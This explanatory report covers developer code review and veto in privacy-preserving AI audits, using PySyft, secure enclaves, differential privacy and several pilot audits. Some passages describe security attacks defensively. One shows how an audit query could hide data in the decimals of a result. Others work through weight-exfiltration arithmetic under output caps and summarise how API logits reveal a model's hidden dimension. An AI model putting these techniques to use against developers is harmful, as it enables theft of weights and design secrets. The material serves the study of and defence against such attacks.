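# Developer review and veto of auditors' code in privacy-preserving AI audits

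## Why developers review auditors' code before it runs

In a privacy-preserving AI audit, an outside party, the *auditor*, examines an AI model, its training data or its usage logs without ever receiving a copy of them. The *developer* is the organisation that owns the model or data. In many such audits, the auditor writes a piece of code, called a *query*, to compute the answer to one question, and submits it to the developer. During *code review*, someone on the developer's staff reads the query and approves it, asks for changes or refuses it. The developer may also inspect the output before the auditor receives it, which is called *result review*. A *veto* is the power to stop a query or hold back its result.

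In a demonstration audit, two non-profits, the AI research group EleutherAI and the privacy-software maker OpenMined, tried to find out whether a training dataset contained documents about certain biological agents. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data* presents the exercise as a way to query a non-public dataset without access to the model or to sensitive data. EleutherAI reports that the evaluator ran a keyword search based on TF-IDF, a formula that gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in one document and the fewer other documents contain it. The evaluator considered more sophisticated methods, such as search by meaning, but did not test them because the aim was to try out third-party evaluation, not to build the best search.

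A commercial developer has several reasons not to hand over such a dataset. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list the cost of assembling it, the private or harmful material it may contain, the competitive advantage of exclusive user data, and data protection law. They add that secrecy can shield a developer from copyright claims. There is little reason for an audit procedure to protect that last interest, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer is withholding data for that reason or for one of the others.

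### Four ways to let an auditor in

The most direct option is to release the dataset or model. The auditor can then investigate any question, including ones that arise only after she has studied the material, but the developer permanently loses control of what it released. In *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, OpenMined argues that nobody can really enforce limits on what a recipient does with information, even under a signed confidentiality agreement. OpenMined's profile on the UK government's website, *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft*, also mentions practical drawbacks for the auditor: a copied model takes computing power and engineering time to get working, and it may come to differ from the version in use.

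With on-site access, the data stays in the developer's building and auditors work with it there. Auditors can ask a wide range of questions, within the developer's rules and resources. But the arrangement limits who can take part, since an auditor has to travel, pass whatever checks the developer sets and work when the facility is open.

A fixed API is a set of functions that outsiders can call over a network. It lets the developer serve many auditors cheaply without anyone travelling, but auditors can ask only what the developer has built a function for. Suppose the developer of the training set offers one function, which reports whether a given document is in the data. Bucknall and colleagues note that a function like this could help to identify copyright violations but would probably not be enough to find all the harmful content. The auditor looking for biological agents would need a new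 function, which the developer could decline to build on grounds of cost. For models, the usual API gives *black-box* access, meaning that the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) describes this kind of testing as mostly asking a machine whether it is safe.

OpenMined's alternative, which it calls a flexible query API, runs the auditor's own code remotely. The auditor writes whatever program the question requires, the program runs where the data is, and only the approved result comes back. This gives auditors most of the freedom of on-site work without the travel, but they cannot browse the data. An auditor who sees a strange number in a result cannot open the documents behind it and has to write and submit another query.

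OpenMined states that an auditor who submits code is asking permission to answer a specific question, and a developer who agrees to run the code grants that permission. The developer can therefore veto a question by refusing to run the code. A fixed API also lets the developer control which questions an auditor can ask, but anyone can read its list of functions before the audit starts. With remote execution, the developer decides query by query, after seeing what the auditor wants to know.

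Developers have serious reasons to want some control. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a project that Google supported, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) sort the security risks of outside evaluation into seven categories, including model theft, accidental exposure and access that persists after the evaluation ends. They rate six types of access, including access to training data, against these risks.

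### The research data centre precedent

OpenMined points to an older example of outsiders analysing data they may not take away, the US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. These are secure rooms where approved researchers work with confidential government records on businesses, households and individuals. In OpenMined's account, a researcher analyses the data at a secure computer, submits code to staff and leaves without results. Staff then review the project and, if it passes, run the code and send the researcher the output.

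Under the current rules in the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers' *Researcher Handbook* (2026), researchers run their own analyses on Census Bureau servers, through terminals without hard drives or internet access. Nobody approves each program before it runs. The main checks are on the project beforehand and the results afterward. Before the work starts, the Census Bureau approves a research proposal and swears in the researcher, who faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine for disclosing confidential information. The Congressional Research Service expects the application process to take 12 to 24 weeks. Before any result leaves, a disclosure officer and a local administrator check whether it could reveal information about individuals or firms and whether it falls within the approved project. Researchers should allow at least six weeks for a typical release.

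So the precedent supports result review well, but code review less well. The Bureau can let a sworn researcher handle the records because she is legally bound and works in a secure room. A remote auditor has taken no such oath, and only her code enters the developer's systems, so the developer inspects the code.

The reviewers' positions also differ, because an AI developer that reviews an audit query is deciding whether someone may look for faults in its own product. Census staff do have an institutional interest, since projects that use the Bureau's data must benefit its programmes, but a typical study of firms or households does not evaluate the Bureau.

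### Structured transparency and its tools

The theory behind remote execution is called *structured transparency*. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) defines it as the degree to which a system enforces a chosen flow of information, meaning who gets to know what, when, and what they may do with it. The paper starts from two problems. Whoever receives information can copy and reuse it (the copy problem), and it is often hard to share one fact without sharing others (the bundling problem). For example, a driver's licence shown as proof of age also reveals a name and address.

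They divide the task into five components, which are easier to grasp with the training set in mind:

- *Input privacy*: the search runs over the documents without the auditor reading them.
- *Output privacy*: the auditor cannot work back from the result to the text of the documents.
- *Input verification*: the auditor can check that the documents searched really are the training set.
- *Output verification*: the auditor can check that the search she submitted is the one that ran.
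- *Flow governance*: each party with a stake in the data has a guarantee about its use, which raises the question of who has authority to change the arrangement.

*Mock assets* are the simplest tool for making this workable. An auditor who cannot see a dataset does not know its column names or text format, so their code tends to crash. To prevent this, the developer supplies an invented dataset with the same structure. In OpenMined's tutorial, the mock version of a chatbot's usage log has the same size, data types and columns as the real one, but made-up values. The auditor develops the query on the mock log, then submits it for use on the real one. Mock data provides no evidence about the real data, though. In the most basic of the five set-ups that OpenMined outlines, the auditor has to trust the developer that the private asset is genuine and that nobody has swapped or edited it.

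A *secure enclave* is a hardware-isolated part of a processor. It addresses a different worry, that whoever operates a computer can look at the data on it, or run a different program from the agreed one and return false results. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the chip generates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts, uses the key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An operator who inspects the memory from outside finds only scrambled data.

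Proof of what software is running depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private signing key, and the manufacturer publishes certificates so that anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes at all. The chip signs a report of these fingerprints, called an *attestation*. Before sending any data, a participant rebuilds the software from public source code (or relies on someone trusted to do so) and checks that the fingerprints match. The participant also supplies a fresh random number for the report to include, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

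The participants still have to trust the manufacturer with the chip's secrets and with the lowest layers of its software, which are closed. They also have to assume that the manufacturer and the cloud provider will not collude against them. In the pilot that Trask and Messing's team ran on a Google model, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, which required more trust in Google.

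Even a perfect attestation establishes only which code ran, not who was entitled to choose it. In the procedure that *Double Blind Evals* sets out, a query runs once both parties have approved it, and the party hosting the enclave has one extra power, to switch it off. The approval rule is software inside the enclave. The parties could load a different rule, such as one that takes approval from a third party, and the chip would attest to that rule in the same way. Choosing the rule is a matter of flow governance, and people have to do it before the hardware can enforce it. So far they have mostly chosen to give developers a veto. Beers and Toner (2025) observe in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that OpenMined's deployments up to that point gave model owners the right to approve or deny every research question.

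### The mutual privacy problem

Much of this machinery grew out of the developer's need for secrecy. Auditors have secrets too, and Bucknall and colleagues' definition covers both sides. M is the developer, or model owner, and E is the auditor, or evaluator. I_M and I_E are the sets of information each has. P_M is the part of I_M that the developer wants to keep from the auditor, which requires P_M ∩ I_E = ∅ (the two sets have nothing in common). P_E is the auditor's equivalent, with P_E ∩ I_M = ∅. R_E is the information the auditor requires from the developer, and R_M is the information the developer requires from the auditor.

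There is a privacy problem if P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, that is, if the auditor requires something that the developer wants to keep private. (The paper's own verbal gloss on this intersection switches the two parties round, but the sets leave no doubt.) The problem is *mutual* if P_E ∩ R_M is not empty either. "Information" has a broad sense here. It includes assurances, and knowledge of what the other party is doing. For the search for biological agents, the four sets might look like this:

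| Set | Whose interest | Possible contents |
|---|---|---|
| P_M | Developer keeps private | The documents, their sources, and whether any of them discuss dangerous agents |
| R_E | Auditor requires | Whether such documents are present and how many; assurance that the dataset is the one used in training |
| P_E | Auditor keeps private | The list of agents, the search terms, the score at which a document counts as a match |
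| R_M | Developer requires | Knowledge of what the code does with the documents; assurance that only the agreed count comes out |

The auditor needs to learn whether the documents are present, which is information the developer wants to keep private. The developer, in turn, needs to see the auditor's code, but the code contains search terms that the auditor wants to keep private. Once a reviewer has read the query, the developer knows those terms, which violates the condition that the developer learns none of the auditor's private information (P_E ∩ I_M = ∅).

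One of the two overlaps is harder to remove than the other. An auditor cannot learn whether the documents are there without learning something the developer would rather keep private, but the developer has no use for the search terms themselves. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers may not need to see the contents of evaluation datasets, but note that wanting assurance that an evaluator is staying within agreed bounds may lead developers to observe the evaluator's activity, which reveals the contents. The auditor then faces the bundling problem too, because she needs to show that her code is harmless and the usual way to do that is to let someone read all of it.

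Developers have good reason to want to read the code. A program with access to the full dataset can do anything with it that the surrounding system allows. A function named "count_matches" could return the matching documents along with the count, or hide a few sentences from them in the later decimal places of an average score. Neither behavior would show up in the auditor's written description of the query. If nobody trustworthy checks the code and nothing in the system restricts what it can do, the developer has in effect released the data.

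But a reviewer who reads the code to rule this out also sees the list of agents, and so learns what the auditor is looking for before the auditor knows whether it is there. Secure hardware alone does not prevent this. When the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tried out an enclave-based evaluation, the setup hid the Institute's biology questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from the Institute, but Beers and Toner report that Anthropic could read the evaluation code.

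## The approval procedure, from mock data to released result

PySyft, OpenMined's free Python library, takes a query through several steps, from a first test on mock assets to the release of the result. OpenMined has reworked the software since its first audit tutorial in 2023, and the versions differ in when the developer sees the result.

### Writing and submitting the query

OpenMined's 2023 tutorial uses a log of text generated by the language model GPT-2. The developer uploads the log with a mock version and names a contact for questions. An auditor called Alice Jay registers an account and opens a project to check the model's outputs for "toxicity, bias, etc." Her code runs the texts through a hate-speech classifier and returns the scores. It also includes a test for attitudes towards demographic groups, but she has disabled it, so the query covers less than the project description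 does.

In version 0.9, from 2024, the server is called a *Datasite*. OpenMined's *When data sharing is a Problem, PySyft 0.9 is the Solution* compares it to a website from which visitors download answers instead of files. OpenMined's *Code API (.code)* requires the auditor to put everything the query uses inside one Python function, including constants, helper functions and the commands that load outside packages. A reviewer can therefore read the whole query in one place, including the auditor's search terms but not the contents of the packages.

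The auditor can test the function in three places. The simplest is her own computer, using a downloaded copy of the mock data. She can also use PySyft to start a temporary server that imitates the developer's, which helps her catch errors that appear only when the code runs remotely. For heavy computations, she may need the developer's own machines, and the developer must enable this for her account. If a query needs software that the server lacks, she must also ask the developer to install it.

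The auditor submits the code with two *policies*, which are rules that PySyft enforces after approval. An input policy names the assets on which the code may run, and an output policy limits how often it may run. OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes the common case, a query that can run only once and on only one dataset. The input policy prevents an auditor from getting code approved for a harmless dataset and then running it on a sensitive one. But an auditor who finds a mistake in her code after its one run needs a new approval to run a corrected version.

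### How the developer replies

Every request is pending, approved or denied, according to OpenMined's *Requests API (.requests)*. Only the developer or the server's administrator can change the status. A denial can include a free-text reason, such as OpenMined's example, "This imposes privacy risks". The server records who made the request, when, and each change of status. Auditors see only their own requests, so an auditor who suspects unequal treatment cannot look up how the developer handled similar code from someone else.

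Requests have no "changes requested" status. In the 2023 tutorial, OpenMined expects the developer and auditor to discuss changes over email or Slack, where the developer might recommend refinements or describe features of the private data that affect the analysis. This advice can be very useful to an auditor who has seen only mock data. It can also lead her to narrow her question, and the request log will show only the versions she submitted, not the messages that led to each change. Anyone who later judges whether the review was fair will need those messages, so the parties should agree at the start to keep them.

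The workflow has no deadline. OpenMined's profile on the UK government's website lists as a benefit that the developer can review code "on their own time, at their own pace". A developer can also leave a request unanswered. OpenMined's *Syncing API (.sync)*, a guide for data owners, explains how to hide an unwanted request and says the owner must then deny it by hand. Until someone does, the auditor can't tell whether the request has been refused or is still waiting for review.

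### Vetoes over the project, the code and the result

A developer can stop an audit by rejecting the project, the code or the result, and the consequences for the auditor differ in each case.

A developer that vetoes a project rejects the research question, so the auditor cannot fix the problem by rewriting the code. A video platform might, for example, decline any research on whether its algorithm favours sexually suggestive videos. PySyft has no clear place to record this decision. In version 0.9, each request has its own approval status, and an auditor can submit code without opening a project. A developer that objects to the question can therefore deny the code and give a technical reason, and the refusal will appear in the log as a dispute about code.

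When the developer vetoes an auditor's code, the auditor can remove the offending lines and try again, because the veto applies to that program and not to the question it was written to answer. OpenMined illustrates the decision with two short functions that an auditor submits for the same small dataset. The first returns the sum of the numbers. The owner rejects the second as malicious because it returns the dataset itself. In a case like this, the developer can point to the line that causes the problem, and the auditor or an outsider can check the objection.

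A veto over the result, after the code has run, has a legitimate use that code review cannot replace. Suppose a query computes the average number of toxic replies per user in each town. Nothing in the code is improper, but if a town has only one user, its "average" is that person's own count. The reviewer can prevent this disclosure only by checking the output or by writing a rule in advance that suppresses small groups.

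In OpenMined's newer package, Syft Client, the data owner must also accept someone as a "peer" before that person can submit any code, according to the package's *Data Owner Guide*. If the developer turns an auditor away at this stage, the auditor has no refused query to show anyone.

### When the developer sees the answer first

In the 2023 tutorial, the developer reads Alice's code, runs it on the real log and stores the answer. The developer then passes that answer to the command that approves the request, and the command puts it on the server for Alice to download. The developer therefore knows Alice's result before approving its release. In this basic set-up, Alice also has to trust that the value she downloads is the one her code produced.

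This is a stronger power than code review, because a reviewer who sees only the code must guess which results will damage the company. Suppose auditors submit 100 queries, 20 of which would reveal a fault. If the developer refuses ten without knowing the results, it will block two of the damaging ones on average, leaving 18 faults in the 90 released results, or 20%. If it sees the results first, it can block ten damaging ones, leaving only ten faults in the 90 released results, or about 11%. An outsider who counted refusals would see ten in both cases.

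Real code review falls somewhere between these two cases, since reviewers know their own product and can often predict an answer. A developer that holds both the data and the full text of the query can also run the query privately at any time, so removing the result check from the written procedure does not guarantee that the developer decides without knowing the answer. That guarantee requires a query that depends on something the developer does not have, such as test questions that only the auditor can read.

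Version 0.9 keeps the trial run. In OpenMined's *Part 4*, the tutorial chapter on reviewing code, a researcher called Rachel asks a data owner called Owen to let her train a small model on breast-cancer data. Owen reads her code and runs it on the mock data, where the model classifies about 59% of the test cases correctly. He then runs it on the real data and gets 97%, so he knows the result before he decides to approve the request. In OpenMined's *Part 5*, Rachel runs the approved code herself and gets the same 97%, so she no longer depends on Owen to deposit the result.

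The software does not force Owen to work in this order. On a single server, the owner can approve a request directly after reading it, as OpenMined does in its guide to requests. An *air-gapped* installation, in which the real data sits on a machine with no outside connection, leaves less choice. The owner carries the code to the isolated machine, runs it there and decides whether to send the result back. According to OpenMined, sharing the result automatically approves the request. The developer can therefore see the result while the auditor is still waiting for approval.

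Syft Client treats approving a job and releasing its output as separate decisions. The owner approves the job, then runs it, and the software shares the output only if the owner chooses to share it. The guide shows how to run jobs with sharing turned off, inspect the results and release them by hand.

| Set-up | Who runs the query on the real data | What the developer knows when it approves | How the auditor gets the result |
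|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 tutorial | The developer | The answer | Approval deposits it |
| Version 0.9, one server | The auditor, usually after a trial run by the developer | The answer, if there was a trial run | She runs the approved code |
| Version 0.9, air-gapped | The developer | The answer | The developer shares it, which counts as approval |
| Syft Client | The developer | The code | The developer shares it in a separate step |

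The separate step in Syft Client helps auditors even though the developer keeps its veto. If a job has passed code review and the output never arrives, the developer can no longer blame the code and has to explain what is wrong with the result. In version 0.9, a denial looks the same whether the owner has only read the query or has also run it. The request details that OpenMined lists include times and status changes, but no entry for a trial run. A procedure that allows result review should record trial runs.

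### Dailymotion and LinkedIn

The first outside researchers to study social media platforms through PySyft did so under the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, technology companies and civil society groups. It formed after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 and streamed the attack live on Facebook. In 2022, New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter launched an initiative under the Call to study recommendation algorithms, and OpenMined built the software. The first phase ended on 11 November 2023, according to OpenMined's profile. By then, four researchers had sent queries to the French video platform Dailymotion and the professional network LinkedIn.

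Beers and Toner describe an audit at Dailymotion in which the company uploaded data to a secure server and gave the researchers a mock version. The data linked each video's title, tags and other details to a measure of how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The researchers proposed to study whether the algorithm amplifies videos with high suggestiveness scores, and sent code with an explanation of the method. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

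LinkedIn's dataset had about 70 million rows, each recording the post that ranked first in a user's feed during one session. OpenDP, a project that develops open-source privacy software, reports that LinkedIn required the researchers to use *differential privacy* and set a budget for each query. Differential privacy adds random noise to a result so that the output says very little about any one person. In formal terms, a query M satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set S of possible results,

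P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. When an auditor asks several questions about the same people, the values of ε add up, and a *privacy budget* caps the total.

The developer's choice of budget can limit an audit even if the developer refuses nothing. For a simple count to which each person contributes at most one, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the count is off by about 10 on average, which makes no difference to a total in the millions but can hide a harm that affected 15 people. An auditor should therefore find out the budget before the audit begins and work out how small an effect she could still detect. She also needs to check how the budget is enforced. PySyft enforced it automatically in the Christchurch Call pilots, but a developer that uses version 0.9 has to write its own enforcement policy.

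The researchers also studied how LinkedIn's algorithms distribute job advertisements across industries and compared how evenly the two platforms spread attention. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that the top 10% of Dailymotion's videos received 75% of recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its content more evenly. The comparison was not especially favourable to Dailymotion, so the published findings did not all favour the companies. But findings alone cannot show whether a platform used its veto selectively. Readers would also need to know how many queries researchers proposed, changed and abandoned.

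The first researcher used her queries to collect descriptive statistics from both platforms so the other researchers could plan their projects around them. The practical lesson in the profile is that auditors who cannot browse a dataset need such a first round. A developer that refuses broad descriptive queries makes every later query harder to design.

### The search of a training set

EleutherAI and OpenMined used result review in a search for biological agents in a training dataset. EleutherAI acted as the developer and hosted the data, which combined ordinary web text and a public collection of instructions with a non-public dataset from the UK AI Safety Institute that was rich in sensitive biological material. The evaluator searched for three fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus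 (RSV).

EleutherAI reports that the search covered over 200,000 documents and flagged roughly 60. The organisers knew which documents were dangerous, so they could measure the search's *precision* (the share of flagged documents that were dangerous) and *recall* (the share of dangerous documents that were flagged).

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Flagged, as a share of all documents |
|---|---|---|---|
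| subtilis | 79% | 79% | 0.01% |
| influenza | 57% | 21% | 0.03% |
| RSV | 60% | 11% | 0.03% |

The figures in the last column correspond to about 20, 60 and 60 documents in a set of 200,000. EleutherAI's total of roughly 60 matches these figures only if the searches flagged mostly the same documents, or if the total refers to a single search.

The search for *subtilis* worked well, probably because the name has few variants. Nine out of ten documents that the RSV search flagged were irrelevant, and it missed two in five of the relevant ones. EleutherAI argues that these errors matter less because the aim was only to find out whether the material was present. That is true when the material is present and somebody has checked the flagged documents. But in a dataset with no dangerous documents, a search this imprecise might still flag a few harmless ones, and an auditor who received only a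 count would wrongly report that the material was there.

Only EleutherAI could have caught such a mistake. Its staff inspected the flagged documents, applying what it calls their "domain expertise and strategic context", and gave the evaluator a summary without the documents. Expertise is a good reason for the developer to review results, since its staff can recognise a false alarm. "Strategic context" is a looser standard, and a commercial developer could use it to justify withholding an accurate but embarrassing result. An auditor who sees only the summary cannot tell whether the staff based it on their expertise or on strategic concerns.

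EleutherAI suggests that a developer might release small samples of documents so that the evaluator can study the errors. It also concludes that evaluators should measure how well their method works before they run it remotely, because performance is hard to measure on hidden data. Mock data is unsuitable for this because its values are invented. The auditor needs her own test set with known answers, and she can then submit the error rates with the code. This lets both sides agree on how far to trust a positive result before either has seen one. EleutherAI left to future work the question of whether the developer ran the query honestly on the promised data.

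### The AI Safety Institute and Anthropic

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 enclave pilot that OpenMined ran with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Neither side could see the other's assets, so the developer had to approve the code without being able to work out the answer in advance. The pilot used public stand-ins for the confidential assets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replaced an unreleased Anthropic model, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, replaced the Institute's tests.

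Each organisation set up its own PySyft server and loaded its asset along with a mock version. OpenMined's software also ran in an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The enclave used an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support enclaves. The parties then connected the three machines. For each connection, one side proposed it, both sides approved it, and staff changed the firewall rules to allow the traffic.

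The evaluation went through four stages. First, a researcher inspected the mock model and mock questions. Second, she wrote the evaluation code, tested it on them and submitted it with policies on which assets it could use, how it would run and who would receive the output. Third, the Institute and Anthropic each reviewed the code and policies. Either could independently check the enclave's attestation, and both had access to a shared log of all project activity. Both then approved and signed all the code that would run in the enclave. Fourth, the model and questions were sent to the enclave in encrypted form, only after both had signed. The enclave ran the evaluation, sent the result to the researcher and shut down, erasing what remained.

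This order prevents a veto over the code from becoming a veto over the result. Anthropic could read how the evaluation would put questions to the model, but it had no copy of the questions to try beforehand. Once it had signed, the agreed policy determined who received the result. In Trask and colleagues' later double-blind procedure, where both sides can redact part of their code, the parties also choose the recipients when they submit the code. Either side can still refuse to sign, and a developer might do so if the visible code suggests an unwelcome line of inquiry.

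Creating, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a joint call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the code and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Trask and colleagues attribute the 71 seconds to unfinished engineering and treat the time spent on agreement as the main finding. Beers and Toner give a less precise figure of under two hours for the run.

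Half an hour is short for one evaluation, but audits usually need many queries. At the same pace, 50 queries would take more than 22 hours of joint calls, though people would presumably get faster with practice. OpenMined wants to reduce this burden by letting developers approve some kinds of request automatically, with privacy tools enforcing the limits. The developer would then decide once, when writing the rule, instead of reviewing each answer before release. An auditor could ask to see the rule in advance.

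Participants found the technical detail hard to follow. Some wanted a simple sign that the enclave was secure, like the padlock in a web browser. The trial also left the model's internal design visible to the researcher, which was harmless for GPT-2 but would be a serious problem for a commercial model. A real evaluation would need many linked graphics chips, whose communication patterns might leak information about the model. Trask and colleagues list both problems as future work.

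### Audits that the developer does not want

All these developers had agreed to take part, and in the two later trials they had little reason to use their vetoes. Nobody would have blamed Anthropic for GPT-2's answers to five biology questions, and EleutherAI was hosting documents that the organisers had planted. Dailymotion had more at stake because the researchers studied its actual algorithm, but it had joined an initiative that aimed to show this kind of research could work.

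People would behave differently in a contested audit than they did in the pilots. The 28 minutes come from a call on which every participant wanted an agreement. A company facing a damaging question might send the code to its lawyers, and the pilot doesn't show how long their review would take. The pilot also had no serious dispute, so it doesn't show how one would be settled if the auditor thought a refusal was unjustified.

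OpenMined nevertheless concludes from the Christchurch Call work that privacy, security and intellectual property are "no longer legitimate barriers" to outside oversight. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that researchers can get useful answers from private data without receiving a copy of it, once the owner agrees. Beers and Toner come close to OpenMined's view, but they warn that many model owners may be less willing to cooperate than those in the pilots, and suggest that legislation could require owners to comply with important research.

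A harder trial would give the developer a reason to reject the auditors' code. The organisers could use EleutherAI's method of planting known faults in a dataset, then reward the reviewing team if the audit found few faults in its product and the team had followed the rules. Some reviewers would see only the code, while others would also see the results. Since the organisers would know the right answer to every query, they could count the faults each group kept from the auditors and record the reasons it gave.

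## What the developer's reviewer should check, and which refusals are justified

To judge a reviewer's reasons, we need to know what an honest reviewer would check. Most of these checks are ordinary security work, and a developer that skipped them would let down its users as well as its shareholders. Beers and Toner, who want more outside scrutiny of AI companies, call the companies' worries about privacy, security and intellectual property legitimate. But they argue that these worries are no longer enough to rule out such scrutiny, because tools now exist to deal with them. A reviewer who raises one of these worries should therefore show how the query under review would cause the harm.

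In OpenMined's *Review Code Request*, the tutorial chapter in which Owen reviews Rachel's cancer study, Owen can see which private assets the code will use, the full code, and the form of the result, a pair of decimal numbers. OpenMined tells owners to check code against their own rules for releasing data and to look out for malicious requests, but leaves the rules to them. For an AI developer, these questions cover most of what matters:

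1. *Can the code reach the network, or files outside its approved inputs?* If it can, data may leave without ever appearing in the result, and the other checks count for little. Trask and colleagues build their double-blind procedure on this test, separating functions that can send data out of the enclave from those that only compute. The developer can also run every query in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment without file or network access, as *X-NegoBox* (2026) proposes for queries on household energy data.

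2. *Is the result large enough to carry the model's weights?* The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

3. *Does the result reveal how the developer built the model?* Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements, including new architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A competitor would gain a lot by learning them. Details of a model's safeguards are sensitive too, because they can help people get around them.

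4. *Could someone learn about an individual from it?* Suppose an auditor learns from one result that 214 users received a toxic reply, and from a later one that 213 of them live outside a certain village. Neither figure identifies anyone, but the difference is one villager. Checking procedures from HBS (2026), Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service for health data, tell researchers to compare tables for this reason. OpenSAFELY is a platform for research on English patient records, and OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* requires researchers to round counts as well as suppress low ones. To the nearest ten, both figures become 210.

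5. *Does the result contain hazardous material?* A search for dangerous documents may return the documents, so the reviewer should ask who will receive them. In the pilot on a Google model, Trask and colleagues used test prompts about chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, among others. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, decrypted the model's answers and evaluated them. A dangerous answer can go to an auditor who is equipped to handle it.

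6. *How much computing will it use?* A developer need not pay for unlimited work, and the usual remedy is to run the query on a sample. But sampling can ruin a search for something rare. If 60 documents out of 200,000 matter, a random 1% sample will miss all of them about 55% of the time. The auditor would do better to offer to pay, or to use a cheaper search method on the whole dataset.

7. *Does the query stay within the agreed scope?* OpenSAFELY's *Permitted outputs policy* requires results to fit the project's purpose. This check is fair only if the parties wrote down the scope before the query arrived. A phrase like "safety research" is so loose that a reviewer could later exclude almost anything.

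Even a careful reviewer may not be able to inspect everything. Google's model ran partly on proprietary code that the pilot team could not replace in the time available, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted the set-up, including the enclave. A developer that insists on reading every line of an auditor's code before an enclave run is asking for more than AVERI got, and has less reason to insist now that software can check hidden code against an allowlist.

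### What an output limit protects

Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and stores each one in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. The weights then take up

10¹² × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes.

If no result may exceed 10 kilobytes (10⁴ bytes), carrying out all the weights would take

2 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁴ = 2 × 10⁸ = 200 million results.

An audit in which people review each result will never come near that number, and the protection does not depend on a reviewer spotting anything. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have taken more than that, whatever the method. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on outbound traffic that take advantage of the weights' large size. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI developers,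 calls for hardware to enforce such limits so that they hold even when nobody detects an attempted theft.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines the danger that a thief could compress the weights first. Under the extreme assumption that compression left one bit per parameter, the number of results would fall to 12.5 million, still far too many for humans to review. But a server that automatically released one result per second would release them all in about 145 days. A developer that automates release should therefore cap the total released over the whole audit as well as the size of each result.

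The calculation also assumes a large model. The SL5 standard requires other controls if a model is not much larger than the outputs people need from it. A small safety filter with 10 million 16-bit parameters takes up 20 megabytes, which would fit into 2,000 results.

A 10-kilobyte cap on results protects the weights but leaves plenty of room for other secrets. Ten kilobytes holds about 1,700 words of English, enough for several private messages or a page of dangerous instructions. A single architectural number, such as the number of layers in the model, fits in 16 bits, which can represent any whole number up to 65,535. One result could hold 5,000 numbers of that size, so the cap does almost nothing to protect design secrets.

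### Design secrets in ordinary answers

An auditor can learn a number that describes a model's architecture without asking for it. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this on commercial models available through an API.

To choose the next word or piece of a word, a language model gives a score to every entry in its vocabulary. It computes all those scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. The length of that list is the *hidden dimension*, h, which measures the model's width and often goes with its overall size. If the vocabulary has l entries, the scores for one prompt are

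z = W · g,

where g is the list of h internal numbers and W is a fixed table of l × h weights. In the LLaMA models that Carlini and colleagues mention, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, while l is 32,000. Because every list of scores comes from only h numbers, no more than h such lists can be independent of one another. Any further list is a combination of earlier ones. Someone who collects enough lists can therefore work out h.

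Carlini and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that they had found every hidden dimension exactly. The hidden dimension of one model, ada, is 1,024, and finding it cost about $1 in queries. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cost about $200 and $800, and OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish those two dimensions. Working at the same time, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) estimated in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension is about 4,096, and reported a cost of under $1,000.

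OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Ellis, Wang and colleagues report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) that most commercial providers now show less of the scores and no longer let users adjust them. However, *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) notes that some major hosted APIs still document such adjustments. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) extends the original result in theory, arguing that outputs can reveal a bottleneck one layer deeper in the model.

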